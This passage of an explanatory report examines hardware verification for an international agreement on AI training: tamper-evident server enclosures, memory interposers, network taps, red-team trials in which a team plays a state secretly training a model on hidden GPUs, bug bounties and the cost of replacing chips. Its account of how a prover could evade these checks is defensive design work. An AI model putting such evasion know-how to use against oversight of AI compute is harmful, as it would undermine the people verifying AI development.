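AI servers are also much harder to enclose than a bank's module, which uses perhaps a few tens of watts. A server with eight B200s uses about 14,000 watts, so its enclosure needs air vents or coolant pipes to remove the heat, as well as openings for thick power cables and fast network links. A probe could enter through any of these openings.

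Tamper-responding enclosures would also complicate repairs, because opening one erases the server's keys. If each of the prover's 1,250 servers needed opening once a year, inspectors from both states would have to watch servers receive new keys 1,250 times a year. If 1% of the enclosures wrongly detected an attack each year, the prover would also lose 12 or 13 servers without warning, possibly in the middle of a training run.

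Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is a more suitable standard for AI governance than absolute protection, as in international nuclear inspections. Inspectors would have to examine a random sample of servers. If the prover had opened 13 of its 1,250 servers to install interposers, inspectors would have to examine about 256 for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would also have to recognise the signs of tampering. That is a lot of work but probably manageable over a year.

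Customers have often had to combine their own enclosures and special chips to get this protection (Sugue, 2026, *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security*), but chip makers are starting to put some of it inside the package. TechPowerUp reports that AMD's new Versal chips have a layer of sensors bonded to the back of the main chip. If someone damages or removes this layer, the chip will not start. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

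The new chips can also check their startup software with more than one signature scheme, so they would not have to depend on ML-DSA alone. But they cannot replace AI GPUs, because the fastest performs 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, less than a fifth of an H100's peak, and protecting the back of a chip does not stop an interposer on its memory. They would better suit a small monitoring device, if both states could accept one made by AMD.

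To test a server enclosure, the two states could give an attack team several sealed servers, months to practise and permission to destroy some. The team would then open half of a new batch, install an interposer in each and reseal them. Inspectors would have to pick out the opened servers without being told which they were. Servers in the same enclosure design should also run at full load for a year to measure false alarms and the cost of cooling.

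### Paying outsiders to attack

The tests so far all need skilled attackers, but chip makers seldom pay outsiders to do this work. Intel told customers that its own staff had found all 21 hardware flaws in a group discovered in 2024. NVIDIA had no bug bounty programme (a standing reward for reporting flaws) when Baker and colleagues wrote their report. Egan (2025) observes in *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* that chip makers and cloud companies are designing protection for AI clusters with little input from the wider security community.

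Larger bounties would help, but a bounty pays only for success, and a team may need a year of expensive work before it knows whether an attack is possible. Governments could instead pay experts for their time and require chip makers to give them source code and circuit designs. Open hardware would make the experts' work easier. Baker and colleagues heard of one laboratory that does 90% of its testing on open-source systems, because they are easier to study and their designers are more willing to make changes.

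Testers should also look for new attacks after each fix. AMD's fix for Fabricked did not prevent Mior, and *SKYFALL* exploited gaps in fixes for an earlier group of flaws. A chip maker that retests only the original attack may therefore miss a similar one.

The most informative test would be a trial of the complete verification system in which one team plays a state that wants to cheat. A reasonable budget for that team is 100 people, one year and $10 million, based on RAND's description of an ordinary operation by a leading cyber organisation. The team would own the servers, as a prover does, and try to train a secret model on 100 GPUs. A second team would play the verifier. Some trials should involve an honest prover to measure false alarms, so the second team would not know whether its opponents were cheating.

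The hardware would not be the main expense. At $30,000 per GPU, the GPUs for 13 servers would cost about $3.1 million, and the organisers could reuse or rent them. If the verifier caught the cheating in ten out of ten independent trials, it could be 95% confident that its detection rate against similar teams was at least 74%. A trick that all ten teams overlooked could still defeat the system, so the teams should have different backgrounds, and some should come from each side's intelligence services. The two states may withhold their best attacks from the trials, so a failed defence would be more informative than a successful one.

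### What an update can fix, and what needs a new chip

Some flaws disappear with an update, while others last as long as the chip.

| Problem | Remedy | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's security processor accepts unsafe settings | New firmware | 61 to 80 days from report to fix for BreakFAST, plus installation |
| Secret seed extracted from AMD's Zen 3 server chip | Another chip | As soon as the owner can replace it with one that lacks the flaw |
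| CPU memory without freshness | New CPU design | No announced date |
| GPU without a dedicated security module | New GPU design | Probably 18 months to four years of development, then about four years of deployment |
| Enclosure that does not reveal tampering | New enclosure around existing chips | Unknown until someone tests a design at full power |

Ansari cites the estimate for a new GPU design in relation to on-chip meters, and a security module seems likely to take about as long. If work began now, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and enough of them would be in use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that a few companies may dominate advanced chip manufacturing for only about that long. Governments will find it harder to get a new feature into all advanced chips when more companies can make them.

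Replacing chips early would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion, at $30,000 each. NVIDIA shipped about that many GPUs in 2023 alone, and shipments have grown a lot since, so replacing every GPU now in use would cost more. At the same price, replacing the prover's 10,000 GPUs would cost $300 million.

However, the memory flaws are in the CPUs, which are cheaper than the GPUs. Four million GPUs fill about 500,000 servers, each with two CPUs. At roughly $10,000 per CPU, replacing all one million would cost $10 billion, one-twelfth of the $120 billion for GPUs. The true figure would be higher, because a new generation of CPU often needs a new motherboard and new memory, and some recent AI systems combine CPUs and GPUs on one board. Even so, the GPU figure is the wrong estimate for fixing the memory flaws.

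Owners replace their AI chips every few years anyway, so if the two states could wait, they would pay only for the development and the added cost of each new chip. A small trusted cluster would require an even shorter wait. Baker and colleagues suggest making a small number of corrected chips for such sites, which would avoid replacing the prover's whole fleet.

### Harden the chips, open the hardware or watch from outside?

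Baker and colleagues list the main problems that engineers and governments still have to solve. Researchers have made uneven progress on them.

| Area | What is missing, according to Baker and colleagues | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Software that checks code and finds weights and data despite disguises; a way to match a scanned chip to its design; vetted open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection; chip makers that adopt them | Open designs exist for the startup component, but not for the whole protected system |
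| Network taps | Software that checks whether a cluster's traffic fits only the declared work; suitable taps; small trusted clusters | A detailed tap design, tested in simulation |
| Physical sensors | Tests for faked code and data; models of how fast declared work should run and how much power it should use; suitable sensors; tamper-proof enclosures | A current sensor that recognised training in a laboratory |
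| All of these | Funding, pilot programmes and attacks by outside teams | Two small trials of confidential evaluations |

Advocates of hardening AI chips can cite commercial demand and the chip's direct access to its own computation. Egan says that clusters of AI chips need efficient attestation and key management, secure links, and protected device memory. Cloud customers want these too, if the chips stay fast and run existing code. This approach would look much stronger if a major manufacturer released a server that protects its memory against replay and the server withstood outside attacks. If chip makers continue to exclude physical attacks from their threat models, a verifier has little reason to wait for them.

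Open hardware deals better with distrust between states if its supporters can rule out decoys and changes made at the factory. A convincing demonstration would have experts from both states scan the same batch of chips, some of them secretly altered, and find the alterations without destroying too many chips. If the experts can do this only with large, older circuits, open hardware belongs in monitoring devices and not in GPUs.

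External devices, which Cankaya favours, could arrive sooner than new chips. But Baker and colleagues point out that outside measurements leave a margin of error, which will matter more over time. Developers need less computing each year to reach a given level of AI capability, so a hidden 1% of a fleet could do more. The case for external devices therefore depends on whether a full-speed prototype can detect small hidden workloads, including those that send almost nothing past the taps.

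Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the methods closest to ready and using improved chips later. That order seems right for deployment but not for research. New chips take the longest, so work on memory and security modules would have to start at the same time as the first tap prototypes. Outside testing should also come early, because it is cheap compared with new chips and could reveal which of the three approaches is failing.

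### Who is paying for the work

Several public bodies have supported parts of this research. The US National Science Foundation and the Kahn Foundation helped fund Toleo. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the 2024 trial of confidential evaluations, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has a research agreement with OpenMined. The evaluation projects develop ways to use existing chips, so they do not address the missing memory protection.

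ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has at least one connection to the field through Egan, who studies hardware security and works with the agency as an "R&D Creator". Baker and colleagues recommend that AI safety institutes, philanthropists and DARPA, the US defence research agency, fund the work on their list. They also suggest that NIST run a contest in which entrants attack the resulting designs.
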